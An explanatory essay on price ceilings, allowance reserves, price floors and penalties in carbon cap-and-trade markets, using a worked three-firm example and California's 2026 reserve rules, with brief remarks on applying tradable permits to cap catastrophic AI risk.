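# Price ceilings and allowance reserves in carbon markets, and whether a cap on catastrophic AI risk could have one

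## What does a cap promise, and what does a safety valve change?

Cap-and-trade limits pollution by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits, called allowances. A government decides how many tons of carbon dioxide a group of companies may emit over some period, issues one allowance for each ton, and requires every company to hand in allowances to match its emissions. The total number issued is the cap. Companies may buy allowances from one another, so emitting a ton has a market price, which moves with the weather, the cost of fuel and the state of the economy. The European Union has run such a market since 2005 and California since 2012. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of north-eastern US states, has run one for power plants since 2009.

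Few governments leave the permit price entirely to the market. Most programmes now have a safety valve, meaning any rule that releases extra permits when the price is high. A hard price ceiling is a promise to sell as many extra permits as buyers need at a fixed price. A reserve is a limited stock of permits that goes on sale at a set price, called the trigger price. Once it sells out, the price can rise again. Some of these rules let companies pay to emit more than the announced total, and others do not.

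The question now matters outside climate policy because some writers on artificial intelligence want to limit the total probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators set a "risk tolerance", the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. If all developers together had to stay under such a maximum, it would amount to a risk budget, which a regulator could divide into tradable risk permits. *Risk Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a system modelled on carbon permits, in which anyone could run a dangerous experiment after buying enough of the budget. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026)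 proposes capping the computing power used in high-stakes training runs and requiring developers with weaker safeguards to hold more permits for the same run. Developers facing a high permit price would have the same reason as polluters to ask for extra permits.

### A market with three firms

Governments give allowances away or auction them. Companies measure and report their emissions, usually every year, and must surrender by a deadline enough allowances to cover those emissions. Nobody can use a surrendered allowance again. A company that is short can cut its emissions or buy allowances. In California it can also buy some offsets, which are credits for emissions cuts made outside the capped industries, according to a December 2025 report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's fiscal adviser.

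Suppose the cap is 100 tons and the market has three firms: a power company, a paper mill and a cement works. Without a cap they would emit 50, 40 and 40 tons, or 130 in all, so they have to cut 30. Each ton a firm cuts costs more than the last. The power company's first ton costs $2 to cut, and the cost rises by $2 with each further ton. The paper mill's costs start at $3 and rise by $3 a ton, and the cement works' start at $6 and rise by $6. In *A Theoretical Model of Optimal Compliance Decisions under Different Penalty Designs*, Restiani and Betz (2010) derive the rule that a profit-seeking firm cuts until one more ton would cost as much as an allowance. If an allowance costs $30, the power company cuts 15 tons, the paper mill 10 and the cement works 5. Those cuts total 30 tons, so $30 is the price at which the firms buy exactly 100 allowances.

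These cuts cost the firms $495 in total. If the government had ordered each firm to cut 10 tons, they would have spent $605, because the cement works would have had to make cuts costing up to $60 a ton while the power company made none costing more than $20. Governments let firms trade to get this saving.

With these costs, each extra dollar on the price leads firms to cut one more ton, so the price in dollars equals the number of tons they must cut. If a recession lowers their uncontrolled emissions to 105 tons, the price falls to $5. Many programmes limit such falls with a price floor, below which the government will not sell allowances at auction. With a floor of $10, the firms cut 10 tons and buy 95 allowances, and five go unsold. RGGI will have a floor of $9.00 in 2027, and its states have committed to removing unsold allowances from circulation. When unsold allowances are removed, a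 floor can only lower emissions.

If a cold winter increases demand and raises uncontrolled emissions to 160 tons, the firms must cut 60 tons. The price doubles to $60, and emissions stay at 100 tons.

If the firms had expected the cold winter, they would have saved allowances for it. Nearly every carbon market allows this, which is called banking. Over one ordinary year and one cold year, the firms have 200 allowances and would emit 290 tons without cuts, so they need to cut 90. Ignoring interest, the cheapest plan is to cut 45 in each year. They emit 85 tons in the ordinary year, bank 15 allowances, and emit 115 tons in the cold year. The price is $45 in both years instead of $30 in the first and $60 in the second. Emissions in the cold year exceed that year's cap by 15 tons, but the two-year total is still 200. Where regulators have restricted banking, prices have spiked or collapsed.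 Murray, Newell and Pizer (2009), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, point to a nitrogen oxide market in California where the price shot up, and to the first phase of the EU market, whose leftover allowances would be worthless once it ended and fell to a price of zero.

A cap in the strict sense guarantees that cumulative emissions will not exceed a number known in advance. Banking is consistent with that guarantee because it moves tons between years without adding any. The total is also what matters for carbon dioxide, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for a long time and the damage depends roughly on how much has built up. The number has to be known in advance because a tax also produces a total, which can be added up afterwards.

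The test covers only what companies may emit under the current rules, so a cap can pass even though a legislature can always rewrite the law. Murray and colleagues think revision of any climate target is almost inevitable after a decade or so. They cite the US sulphur dioxide market, where the government decided in 2005 to halve the limit starting in 2010. But a legislature has to amend a cap openly, and it may tighten the cap as well as loosen it.

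### Five designs against the test

Suppose the regulator adds a safety valve at $40 in the cold year, when firms have no banked allowances. At that price the firms would cut 40 tons and need 120 allowances, 20 more than exist. If the regulator sells only a reserve of 10 allowances on top of the cap, it covers half the shortage and the price settles at $50. If it sells an unlimited number, it covers the whole shortage and the price stays at $40.

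| Rule in the cold year | Price | Extra permits sold | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valve | $60 | 0 | 100 tons |
| Reserve of 10 above the cap, trigger price $40 | $50 | 10 | 110 tons |
| Unlimited sales at $40 | $40 | 20 | 120 tons |

Depending on its size, a reserve can work like either of the designs next to it in the table. Murray and colleagues, who argued for reserves before any large carbon market had adopted one of this type, note that a reserve too big to exhaust is a hard ceiling. A reserve with no allowances in it leaves a plain cap.

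**A reserve inside the cap.** Here the regulator fills the reserve from the 100 allowances themselves, selling 90 and holding back 10. When the cold winter comes, it releases the 10 and the price is $60, the same as with no valve. Without the release, the price would have been $70. But firms pay more in ordinary years, when selling only 90 allowances raises the price from $30 to $40, which already reaches the trigger. The design passes the test outright. It can bring the price below the no-valve level only by carrying over allowances from several quiet years to use in a bad one. California fills its reserve from allowances within its cap, according to *Cost Containment Information*, a page by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the market.

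The regulator can also stock the reserve by borrowing from future years, so that each allowance released now lowers a later cap. Murray and colleagues doubt that this does much when firms are already banking allowances, because firms would save the released allowances for the years they were borrowed from. Borrowing helps when a shock arrives early, before firms have banked any allowances.

**A reserve outside the cap.** The 10 allowances are now added to the 100, and any that nobody buys disappear. The programme still guarantees a limit, but the limit is 110. Murray and colleagues describe the result as a range, with an aspirational target at the bottom and the maximum allowable emissions at the top. Such a programme promises only the top figure. RGGI's reserve works like this. For 2027, ten of its states have set a cap of 69.8 million tons and two further blocks of about 11.75 million allowances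 each, so they can issue allowances for up to about 93 million tons that year, a third more than the stated cap.

Under a hard price ceiling, the regulator sells unlimited allowances at the ceiling price, so emissions have no fixed limit. Emissions in the cold year are 120 tons because uncontrolled emissions were 160; had they been 190, the firms would have emitted 150. As with a tax, the regulator knows the price in advance and learns the quantity later. Germany's national market for fuels went further in its first years and sold every allowance at a fixed price, which rose from €25 in 2021 to €55 in 2025, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, an online comparison of emissions markets.

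Some drafters have tried to limit the sale of extra permits under a hard price ceiling. The Bingaman–Specter bill, which was before the US Senate when Murray and colleagues wrote, would have required companies to use the extra permits in the year they bought them, so sales in any year could not have exceeded that year's emissions. This is a very loose limit, and companies could have got round part of it by using the extra permits to cover current emissions and banking their ordinary allowances.

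**Unlimited sales with a make-good rule.** A make-good rule is a duty to cancel out each extra permit with an equal cut elsewhere or later. On paper this restores the cap's guarantee, but in practice that depends on what the regulator owes. Suppose it owes only the money it collected. It sells 20 extra permits at $40 and must spend the $800 on cuts outside the market. If those cuts cost $40 a ton or less, the money covers all 20 tons. At $50 a ton it covers 16, and total emissions rise by four tons. The cuts must also be real, and they must be ones that would not have happened anyway. California's price ceiling had a spending rule of this kind until the legislature redirected the money in 2025.

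Suppose instead that the regulator must repay the extra tons by taking them out of the next year's cap. After the cold winter, the firms return to ordinary demand with 80 allowances instead of 100. The price would be $50 without further sales, so the valve opens again, the regulator sells 10 more allowances, and emissions are 90 tons. In the third year the cap is 90 and the price is $40, so no new sales are needed. The firms have emitted 120, 90 and 90 tons, which add up to the 300 that the plain cap would have allowed. But if the cold winters keep coming, the firms emit 120 tons every year and the debt grows by 20 tons each time. After five years it equals a full year's allowances. By then the extra sales have undone the repayments as well as the cap, and the rules set no date by which the debt must stop growing. A make-good rule passes the test only if the regulator cannot sell extra allowances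 to offset the repayment.

**Release at an official's discretion.** Murray and colleagues discuss handing the reserve to an independent board, similar to a central bank, because a legislature may be too slow to adjust prices and quantities as conditions change. They leave open how far legislated rules should bind the board, which determines whether a fixed limit remains. If the cap is 100 allowances and the board can choose only when to release a reserve of 10, the limit is 110. If it can also choose how many to release, there is no fixed limit, whatever its members intend, and companies will plan around their guess about what the board will do under pressure. Programmes can also combine automatic and discretionary rules. California's 2025 legislation tells CARB to consider measures such as modifying the price ceiling if it finds that the existing rules do not protect consumers adequately.

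### Fines that work as ceilings

Every cap-and-trade law needs a penalty for companies that surrender too few allowances. Depending on its terms, that penalty can act as an unlabelled safety valve and undo the cap.

Suppose that in the cold year there is no reserve or ceiling, and the penalty is $40 for each missing allowance, with nothing further to pay. No firm will pay more than $40 for an allowance, because the fine is cheaper. The firms make the cuts that cost less than $40, pay the fine for the allowances they still lack, and emit 120 tons, and the allowance price is $40. The outcome is the same as with unlimited sales at $40, except that the firms have broken the law. Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy*, call such a penalty "formally analogous" to a safety valve. In Restiani and Betz's model, which assumes that the regulator catches every shortfall,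 firms also break the rule when the fine is lower than the allowance price would otherwise be, and the price falls to the level of the fine.

Denmark, for example, limited electricity producers' emissions to about 30% below their 1994–98 average and charged a penalty of 40 kroner a ton, then about $5, for any excess. Jacoby and Ellerman judged that companies would very probably pay the penalty, and described the scheme as "a tax with tradable exemptions".

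The result changes if firms that pay the fine must still hand in the missing allowances. A firm that falls short then pays $40, plus at least $30 for the missing allowance a year later. Falling short therefore costs at least $70, so firms buy allowances at $60 instead. The price goes to $60 and emissions stay at 100. After a worse shock, some firms would pay the fine and emissions that year would exceed 100, but the next year's would have to be lower by the same amount. The fine in effect lets firms borrow allowances from the next year at a high cost. It limits the price within a single year, at a level that moves with the expected cost of next year's allowances, but it doesn't increase cumulative emissions.

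The EU market uses this form. A company pays €100 for each ton it has failed to cover and must still surrender the missing allowances the following year (provision quoted in Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013). The US sulphur dioxide programme likewise fined companies $2,000 a ton and deducted the missing allowances. RGGI's rules as of 2010, which Restiani and Betz list, required three allowances for every one missing, so a company's failure to comply would eventually have lowered total emissions.

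## Why do economists recommend a ceiling on permit prices?

Many economists have recommended a price ceiling in some form since the 1970s, even though a hard ceiling gives up the fixed limit on emissions. They argue that a regulator has to choose a cap or a tax years before anybody knows how much the cuts will cost. If the regulator knew the cost in advance, the choice would hardly matter. In the three-firm market, a cap of 100 tons and a tax of $30 a ton both lead the firms to cut 30 tons in an ordinary year. When cuts cost more or less than usual, the cap still holds emissions at 100 tons but the permit price changes, whereas under the $30 tax emissions change.

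### Prices or quantities

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each kind of error costs society more. Suppose the regulator must commit to a single number, either a price or a quantity, before learning the firms' costs. The advantage of the price over the quantity is approximately

Δ = (σ² / 2C″²) × (C″ + B″)

Δ is the expected gain to society, in dollars, from using the best price instead of the best quantity, so a negative Δ means the quantity is better. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how many dollars the cost of the next ton rises with each ton cut. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is zero or negative because each further ton cut usually prevents no more harm than the one before. σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the average squared gap between the cost the regulator expected for the next ton and the true cost.

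Multiplying out the formula gives two terms. The first, σ²/2C″, is the money firms save under a price, because they cut emissions more when cuts are cheap and less when cuts are expensive. The second, σ²B″/2C″², is the extra harm from letting emissions vary. A price therefore does better than a fixed quantity when marginal costs rise more steeply than marginal damages, and worse when they rise less steeply.

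Suppose the three firms' uncontrolled emissions are equally likely to turn out to be 120 or 140 tons. Each further ton cut costs $1 more than the last, so C″ is 1. At any given level of emissions, the next ton then costs $10 less or $10 more to cut than the regulator expected, so σ² is 100.

The first case has steep costs and flat damages. Every ton does $30 of harm, however many tons there are, so B″ is 0. Under a cap of 100 tons, firms cut either 20 or 40 tons, at a cost of about $230 or $860, which averages $545. Under a tax of $30 a ton, they cut 30 tons in either case and spend $495. Emissions are then 90 or 110 tons, which still average 100, so the average harm is the same as under the cap. The tax is better by $50 on average, which matches the formula: (100/2) × (1 + 0) = 50.

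The cap does better when marginal damage rises faster than marginal cost. Suppose the next ton does $10 of harm when emissions are 90 tons, $30 at 100 tons and $50 at 110 tons, so B″ is −2. The tax still saves the firms $50. But emissions of 110 tons do $400 more harm than 100 tons, while 90 tons do only $200 less. The variation adds $100 of harm on average, so the cap is better by $50. The formula gives (100/2) × (1 − 2) = −50.

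Weitzman thought that a price could be a disastrous choice far more often than a quantity could. The loss from using a price grows without limit as damages become steeper or costs become flatter. When costs are flat, a small mistake in the price changes emissions a lot. One of his examples of steep damages is the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming, and a threshold for catastrophe would be a more extreme case.

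Most economists put carbon dioxide in the other group, because one year's emissions add little to the stock of gas in the atmosphere. In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer (1997) estimated that annual emissions of about 10 billion tons of carbon equaled 6% of the 170 billion tons that had built up since pre-industrial times. The first ton cut in a year therefore prevents about as much harm as the last. Jacoby and Ellerman agreed, unless emissions were about to push the climate past some threshold, such as the break-up of the Antarctic ice sheets. In 2002, they saw no evidence that the climate was close to one.

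### Permits with a fee and a subsidy

The regulator can combine the two instruments. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed issuing permits, charging firms a fee for each ton they emit without one, and paying them a smaller subsidy for each permit they leave unused. The fee puts a ceiling on the permit price, as a fine would, and the subsidy puts a floor under it. Between the two, the scheme works as an ordinary cap.

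With the best combination of its three numbers, such a scheme does at least as well as a tax or a cap alone, because it includes both as special cases. If the regulator sets the fee equal to the subsidy, every ton costs a firm the same amount, as under a tax. If it sets a very high fee and no subsidy, only the permits matter, as under a cap.

In the example with steep damages, the combination is better than either policy alone. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits, with a fee of $36 and a subsidy of $24. When uncontrolled emissions are 140 tons, the firms cut 36 tons and emit 104. When uncontrolled emissions are 120 tons, they cut 24 and emit 96. The table adds the average cost of the cuts to any extra harm from emissions varying around 100 tons.

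| Policy | Flat damages | Steep damages |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 tons | $545 | $545 |
| Tax of $30 | $495 | $595 |
| Best mix of permits, fee and subsidy | $495 | about $529 |

If every extra ton of emissions does the same damage, the best mix of permits, a fee and a subsidy is a tax. If the damage per extra ton rises steeply, the best mix lets emissions rise a little when cuts are expensive and makes them fall a little when cuts are cheap. Murray and colleagues describe the ideal as a supply of permits whose price rises in line with the damage from each extra ton. The fee and subsidy approximate that supply with two price steps.

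### What a ceiling was worth in climate simulations

Pizer estimated this for climate change in a working paper that preceded the journal article Pizer (2002), *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change*. For 2010, the paper estimated that the cost of cutting the next ton would rise by $5.40 for every further billion tons of carbon cut, while the harm prevented by the next ton would change by about a tenth of a cent. With these estimates, Weitzman's formula gave taxes an advantage of about $25 billion for that one year, or $10 billion when discounted to 1995. A direct simulation without the formula's simplifying assumptions also favored taxes, but by only about $2.2 billion.

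Pizer then used a version of the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate to simulate policies that began in 2010 and ran for more than two centuries. Pizer ran the model with 8,000 combinations of uncertain quantities, such as population growth, the cost of cutting emissions and the sensitivity of the climate. Compared with doing nothing, the best series of annual caps was worth $69 billion, and the best tax, starting at about $7 per ton of carbon ($2 per ton of carbon dioxide), was worth $337 billion. The best hybrid, a cap with unlimited extra permits at a trigger price, was worth only about $2 billion more than the tax.

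The hybrid mattered much more when the cap was badly chosen. Governments were then discussing holding emissions at their 1990 level, which was far too strict under Pizer's model. The next table shows what that target was worth with different trigger prices, in 1989 dollars.

| Trigger price per ton of carbon | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| $5 | +$181 billion |
| $20 | +$272 billion |
| $50 | +$146 billion |
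| $100 | −$287 billion |
| No ceiling | −$3,359 billion |

Even the $100 ceiling removed more than 90% of the loss, although Pizer put the chance of the government selling any extra permits in 2010 at barely one in four. Most of the expected loss came from a minority of scenarios in which economies grew fast and cutting emissions was very expensive.

At the lower trigger prices, though, the government would sell extra permits in nearly every scenario, so the gain comes largely from abandoning a target that was too strict according to the model, rather than from insurance against unexpectedly high costs. That gain would shrink or disappear if climate damage were many times greater than Pizer assumed. Pizer also assumed that damages rise smoothly with temperature and that firms cannot bank permits. He notes that cheap carbon-free technology would flatten the cost curve and weaken the case for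 a price.

### Why the reserve should be limited

Banking weakens the case for an unlimited ceiling. If firms expect a much tighter cap in future, they will buy as many permits as they can at today's ceiling price and save them. Murray and colleagues point to the US sulphur dioxide market, where the price began to climb in 2004, six years before the tighter limit was due. They expected carbon cuts of 10–20% a decade, so firms holding an extra year's worth of permits could delay a decade's cuts by five to ten years.

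They therefore proposed limiting the extra permits to perhaps 10–20% of the annual cap. They argued that this would be enough to cover a cold winter or an economic boom but too little to undermine a later cap. To set the limit, a regulator could run many forecasts with the price held at the trigger and see how many extra allowances firms would need. A limit also fits the science better over long periods. The harm per ton hardly changes with one year's emissions but rises over several decades of them, so each extra block of permits ought to cost more than the last.

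Economists also considered politics. In October 1997 seventeen environmental groups wrote to the US president to oppose a safety valve, but in 2008 some leading groups backed a Senate bill that contained a limited reserve. Murray and colleagues counted this support as a practical advantage because they thought a flawed climate law was better than none.

Murray and colleagues also argued that a cap with banking might be better than a tax. Suppose firms learn that the government will have to tighten its policy in five years. Under a tax, they have little reason to cut more until the tax changes. Under a cap, they start saving allowances immediately, which raises today's price and lowers today's emissions. The argument holds only if firms can borrow allowances from future years as well as bank them, and correctly foresee what the government will do. Few programmes allow much borrowing, and firms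 in a new market have not had time to save allowances. Murray and colleagues wanted a reserve mainly to make up for these limits. Jacoby and Ellerman had reached a similar view. They thought a safety valve could help at the start, after which banking would limit high prices in much the same way and also support the price when costs were low.

Weitzman later disputed the claim about banking in *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2019), which modelled firms that learn their future costs two periods before the regulator does. In that model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always gives a better expected result than permits that firms can move between years. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the government eventually learns the true costs and benefits and resets the cap to match, and that firms act in anticipation of the reset. Their argument is weaker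 where a government is slow to learn or to act.

### Why a ceiling needs a floor

A ceiling on its own lowers the average price as well as the highest one. In the three-firm example with a plain cap, the price is $20 or $40 and averages $30. With a ceiling of $36, the price is $20 or $36 and averages $28. Emissions, which were always 100 tons, are now 100 or 104 and average 102. Adding a floor of $24, at which the government withdraws allowances, brings the averages back to $30 and 100 tons.

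Investors respond to the average permit price. Coal and gas plants need permits, so a higher permit price raises the price of electricity, and wind farms earn more. Burtraw and Palmer, in *Dynamic Adjustment to Incentive-Based Environmental Policy to Improve Efficiency and Performance*, tested a price ceiling in a detailed model of the US electricity market in which the future price of natural gas was uncertain. With a ceiling alone, companies invested less in renewable power, and expected emissions rose. Adding a price floor returned both nearly to their levels with neither a ceiling nor a floor. The ceiling alone still improved overall welfare, counting environmental benefits, and the floor improved it further.

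Price collapses in past markets are another reason for a floor. Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn (2010), in *A Symmetric Safety Valve*, found that these had mattered more than price spikes. In the sulphur dioxide market, emissions cuts were much cheaper than expected, but the fixed cap gave companies no reason to cut further. They estimated that a price floor would have been worth between $1.5 billion and $8.25 billion a year from 1995 onwards.

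Critics had objected that a price floor would subsidize polluters by forcing the government to buy back allowances it had given away. Burtraw and colleagues answered that a government that auctions its allowances would not need to buy any back. In *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program*, the Congressional Budget Office expected a floor to raise prices in the early years but probably not to reduce emissions over the life of a policy with banking. A floor can offset the extra emissions a ceiling allows only if the price falls to the floor and the government keeps the unsold allowances off the market permanently.

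### Hard and soft collars

A price collar combines a ceiling and a floor. A hard collar allows unlimited sales at the ceiling, while a soft collar limits them to a reserve. *Soft and hard price collars in a cap-and-trade system* (Fell, Burtraw and colleagues, 2012) compared the two in a multi-year simulation with random changes in firms' uncontrolled emissions and in the cost of cutting them. Both types removed allowances from the market when the price fell to the floor.

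Each increase in the size of the reserve lowered the expected cost of compliance, but by less than the one before, and a modest reserve achieved most of the savings. The three-firm market shows why this is plausible. In the cold year, when uncontrolled emissions were 160 tons, the first ten extra allowances spare the firms cuts costing $50 to $60 a ton, and the next ten spare them cuts costing $40 to $50. In a milder winter the firms would not need the second ten.

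A soft collar also limits emissions, so Fell and colleagues concluded that a fairly small reserve could give considerable assurance about cost without risking runaway emissions.

A fair comparison of costs has to hold expected emissions equal, since a policy can cost less simply because it lets firms emit more. *Alternative Approaches to Cost Containment in a Cap-and-Trade System* (Fell and Morgenstern 2009) did this, using values relevant to the climate bills then before the US Congress. A collar, which combines a price ceiling with a price floor, cost less than a ceiling alone for the same expected emissions, because the floor kept firms making cheap cuts when prices fell. *Collaring Price Volatility in a Carbon Offset Market*, a related article in *Resources* magazine, estimated that a traditional cap might cost about 15% more a year than a collar with the same expected cuts. That saving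 is useful but much smaller than the fivefold gap between Pizer's best tax and best cap.

### Objections and replies

Environmental groups have argued that a ceiling weakens the incentive to invest. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American group, wrote that a safety valve "limits the economic opportunity of those who develop cleaner technology". Murray and colleagues replied that a policy should encourage only as much innovation as society is willing to pay for. That reply holds only if the ceiling is close to the true damage per ton, but governments often choose a ceiling because it is politically acceptable.

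A price floor better answers the concern about lost investment, since it largely restored investment in Burtraw and Palmer's simulation. Resources for the Future's *Addressing Price Volatility in Climate Change Legislation* adds that investors demand a lower return on new technology when prices are steadier. Pizer also argued that under a strict cap, firms may gain by delaying research and keeping old plants open, because the government might loosen the target if costs are high. A firm that can always buy permits at a known price gains nothing by exaggerating its costs.

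The Environmental Defense Fund's objection about emissions, that "a safety valve destroys the cap", is harder to answer. One reply is that the regulator can issue fewer permits at the start. Stranlund (2009) showed that when damages rise with emissions, the best hybrid has fewer permits than the best plain cap and a ceiling above the best tax, and that expected emissions may be higher or lower than under the cap or the tax. In the three-firm example, 96 permits with a ceiling of $36 lead to emissions of 96 or 104 tons, the same as 100 permits with both a ceiling and a floor. This restores the average, but the regulator still can't know the total in advance.

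Jacoby and Ellerman doubted that a strict target and a low ceiling could coexist for long. They considered a proposed US ceiling of $25 per ton of carbon alongside the US target in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for industrial countries. Even if the ceiling had risen by 7% a year, US emissions would not have fallen to the target for many decades, if ever. They expected a permanent quarrel over the missed target, and thought governments would be more likely to abandon the gradually rising price than the target. Companies worried instead that governments would use a low ceiling to win support for a strict target, then raise the ceiling quickly to meet it.

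Ceilings also make it difficult to join two markets. Suppose one country has a ceiling of $40, and its neighbour has no ceiling and a permit price of $60. Once firms can trade across the border, they buy permits from the first government at $40 and sell them in the second country until the price there falls to $40 too. The neighbour's companies then emit more than its cap allows, although its government never agreed to a ceiling.

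Jacoby and Ellerman considered several remedies. Governments could allow only official exchanges between states, but that would lose most of the benefit of trade. They could ban sales from any country whose ceiling was below the international price, but fluctuating prices and banked permits would make the ban unworkable. Or they could agree on one common ceiling, but if firms reached it often, it would in effect be a worldwide carbon tax, which Jacoby and Ellerman did not think governments could agree on. They concluded that countries would have to phase out their safety valves before an international market could work well. A limited reserve reduces the problem, because the first country can add no more permits to the joint market than its reserve contains.

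## How does California release extra allowances, and is its ceiling still backed by emission cuts?

California sells extra allowances from a limited reserve. Once the reserve is empty, it sells them at a hard price ceiling. The reserve has two tiers, each with its own price. All three prices rise every year by 5% plus inflation.

| Source of extra allowances | Price in 2026 | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
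| Reserve, Tier 1 | $65.31 | 66.8 million |
| Reserve, Tier 2 | $83.92 | 89.5 million |
| Price ceiling | $102.52 | 77.7 million, then unlimited |

### Who can buy, and when

CARB auctions allowances every quarter, jointly with Québec, whose market is linked to California's. If the auction price reaches 80% of the Tier 1 price, CARB must offer a reserve sale in the next quarter. The threshold was 60% until the end of August 2026. For 2026, the change raised it from $39.19, the figure in CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025), to about $52. CARB also offers a sale every September whatever the price, because companies must surrender allowances by November 1.

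CARB offers the whole reserve at every sale. Under CARB's *Final Regulation Order*, a company must apply at least 20 days ahead and submit a bid guarantee at least 12 days ahead. If nobody does, CARB holds no sale. Only companies that must surrender allowances in California, including those that chose to take on that duty, can take part. Traders can bid at the ordinary auctions but not at reserve sales, and Québec's companies cannot buy from California's reserve.

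CARB fills bids for Tier 1 first and then moves to Tier 2. If companies ask for more than a tier contains, each gets a share in proportion to its bid. The allowances go into the buyer's compliance account and cannot be resold. But the buyer can sell ordinary allowances it no longer needs, so a reserve sale would lower the price for everybody.

A ceiling sale can take place only between the September reserve sale and the November deadline, and only if both reserve tiers are empty. A company may buy only as many allowances as it lacks for that deadline. A refinery that owes one million allowances and holds 900,000, for example, may buy up to 100,000 at the ceiling price, for about $10.3 million. Because companies cannot buy extra allowances to save, the rule limits the stockpiling that Murray and colleagues expected under an unlimited ceiling. A company could get around part of the limit by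 selling ordinary allowances to a trader beforehand and then buying at the ceiling price to cover its own emissions.

CARB first fills orders at the ceiling from a stock of 77.7 million allowances that it moved out of an older reserve at the end of 2020. According to CARB's *Detailed Price Ceiling Sale Requirements and Instructions* (2025), 40.6 million of these were original reserve allowances, and the other 37.1 million were allowances for 2016 and 2017 that had gone unsold at auction for more than two years. When this stock runs out, CARB creates new permits, called price ceiling units, and sells them at the same price. If companies short of permits ordered 80 million, 77.7 million would come from the stock and CARB would create the other 2.3 million, which are the only ones that would add to the caps.

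The older reserve opened in 2013 with three tiers, priced at $40, $45 and $50, and had no ceiling above them. The legislature ordered the present design in 2017, in a law known as AB 398. The new design made extra allowances unlimited at the ceiling price and lowered the price of the first tier. Even without inflation, the yearly 5% increase would have taken the lowest of the old tiers above $56 by 2020, but the new Tier 1 opened in 2021 at $41.40. The ceiling opened at $65. The full social cost of a ton of emissions was only one of six factors CARB had to weigh in setting the ceiling. Others included the effect on households and businesses and the risk that companies would move their emissions out of the state.

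### Why no company has used the reserve

According to CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*, auction prices triggered five reserve sales between 2018, when the 60% threshold took effect, and April 2026. CARB held none of them because no qualified company applied. None of the annual September sales went ahead either. In its *Reserve Sale Notice* (2026), CARB scheduled the next one for September 30, 2026, again on condition that a company qualified.

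CARB must offer a sale even when the auction price is well below the price at the sale. The highest auction price so far was $41.76 in February 2024, according to the Senate Committee on Environmental Quality's *AB 1207* (2025), an analysis written for state lawmakers. That was 74% of the Tier 1 price, then $56.20, so CARB had to offer a sale. But a company that could buy allowances for about $42 had no reason to pay $56. Under the new 80% threshold, the February 2024 price would not have triggered a sale.

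Prices have fallen since then. Allowances sold for $28.76 in August 2025. In February 2026 companies paid only the floor price and left some allowances unsold (von Kaenel and Mulkern, *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction*, 2026). In May 2026 the price was $28.81, 87 cents above the floor (von Kaenel, *California carbon market rises slightly before pivotal CARB vote*, 2026). By the November 18 auction it had recovered to $32.88, which is half the Tier 1 price and less than a third of the ceiling (Ministère de l'Environnement, *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction*, 2026).

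Prices are low partly because companies hold so many spare allowances. They had banked about 379 million by December 2024, according to *CARB's cap-and-invest rulemaking* (2026), a presentation by University of Pennsylvania researcher Danny Cullenward. He is also vice chair of the state's independent advisory committee on the market, but was speaking personally. The bank is more than twice the size of the reserve, and in a shortage companies would use up much of it before they paid $65. Prices could also rise if California links its market with Washington's. Governor Gavin Newsom announced in September 2026 that it would, according to CalMatters' *California's carbon market changed this year* (2026).

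California's price floor does less to reduce the total number of allowances than RGGI's will. CARB holds back unsold allowances and returns them to auction after two consecutive auctions have settled above the floor, adding at most 25% to the number already planned for sale. Ordinary allowances that stay unsold for more than two years go into the reserve. The floor therefore delays the sale of allowances and can make them more expensive, but they remain available.

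### A forecast of floor or ceiling prices

In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2019), Borenstein, Bushnell, Wolak and Zaragoza-Watkins used information available before California's carbon market opened to study where its allowance price would settle. They concluded that the price would very probably end up at or near the floor or the ceiling, because emissions depend heavily on the economy and the state's other climate policies, and firms respond only weakly to any allowance price that politicians would accept.

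Suppose the three firms respond more weakly than before, together cutting only a fifth of a ton for each extra dollar on the price. They then cut two tons at a floor of $10 and eight tons at a ceiling of $40. If the cap is 100 tons and uncontrolled emissions are equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 130 tons, the price lies between the floor and the ceiling only when uncontrolled emissions are between 102 and 108 tons, which happens 12% of the time. The price is at the floor and at the ceiling 44% of the time each.

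Recent prices mostly fit the forecast. The price was at the floor in February 2026, less than a dollar above it in May and about $5 above it in November. CARB also reprinted a comment on the 2026 rules that described prices as historically closer to the floor than to either tier or the ceiling.

The 2024 peak of $41.76 fits the forecast less well. The floor rises at the same yearly rate as the tiers, so it must have been about $24 at the time, which put the peak roughly midway between the floor and Tier 1. Banking can produce such a price even if the forecast is right, because a company that may need its allowances in a later year will pay something in between if it thinks the price could end up at either extreme. The price was back at the floor two years later.

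The other half of the forecast, a price at the ceiling, is untested because prices have never come close to it. If the economists are right that firms respond weakly to prices, a lasting shortage could push the price above both tiers. The rules at the ceiling therefore matter more than one might assume from the reserve going unused.

### From ton-for-ton cuts to rebates

In 2017, California's AB 398 required CARB to spend the money from extra permits sold at the price ceiling on emissions cuts, "on at least a metric ton for metric ton basis". The cuts had to be permanent and verifiable, and they had to go beyond what the law already required and what would have happened anyway. In CARB's regulation, this duty applied to price ceiling units but not to the older allowances in the ceiling stock, which came from earlier caps.

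In the example above, CARB creates 2.3 million units and receives about $237 million for them. Under AB 398, it would have had to use that money to buy at least 2.3 million tons of emission cuts. That would have been enough if the cuts cost no more than $102.52 a ton on average, and the law named no other source of money if they cost more.

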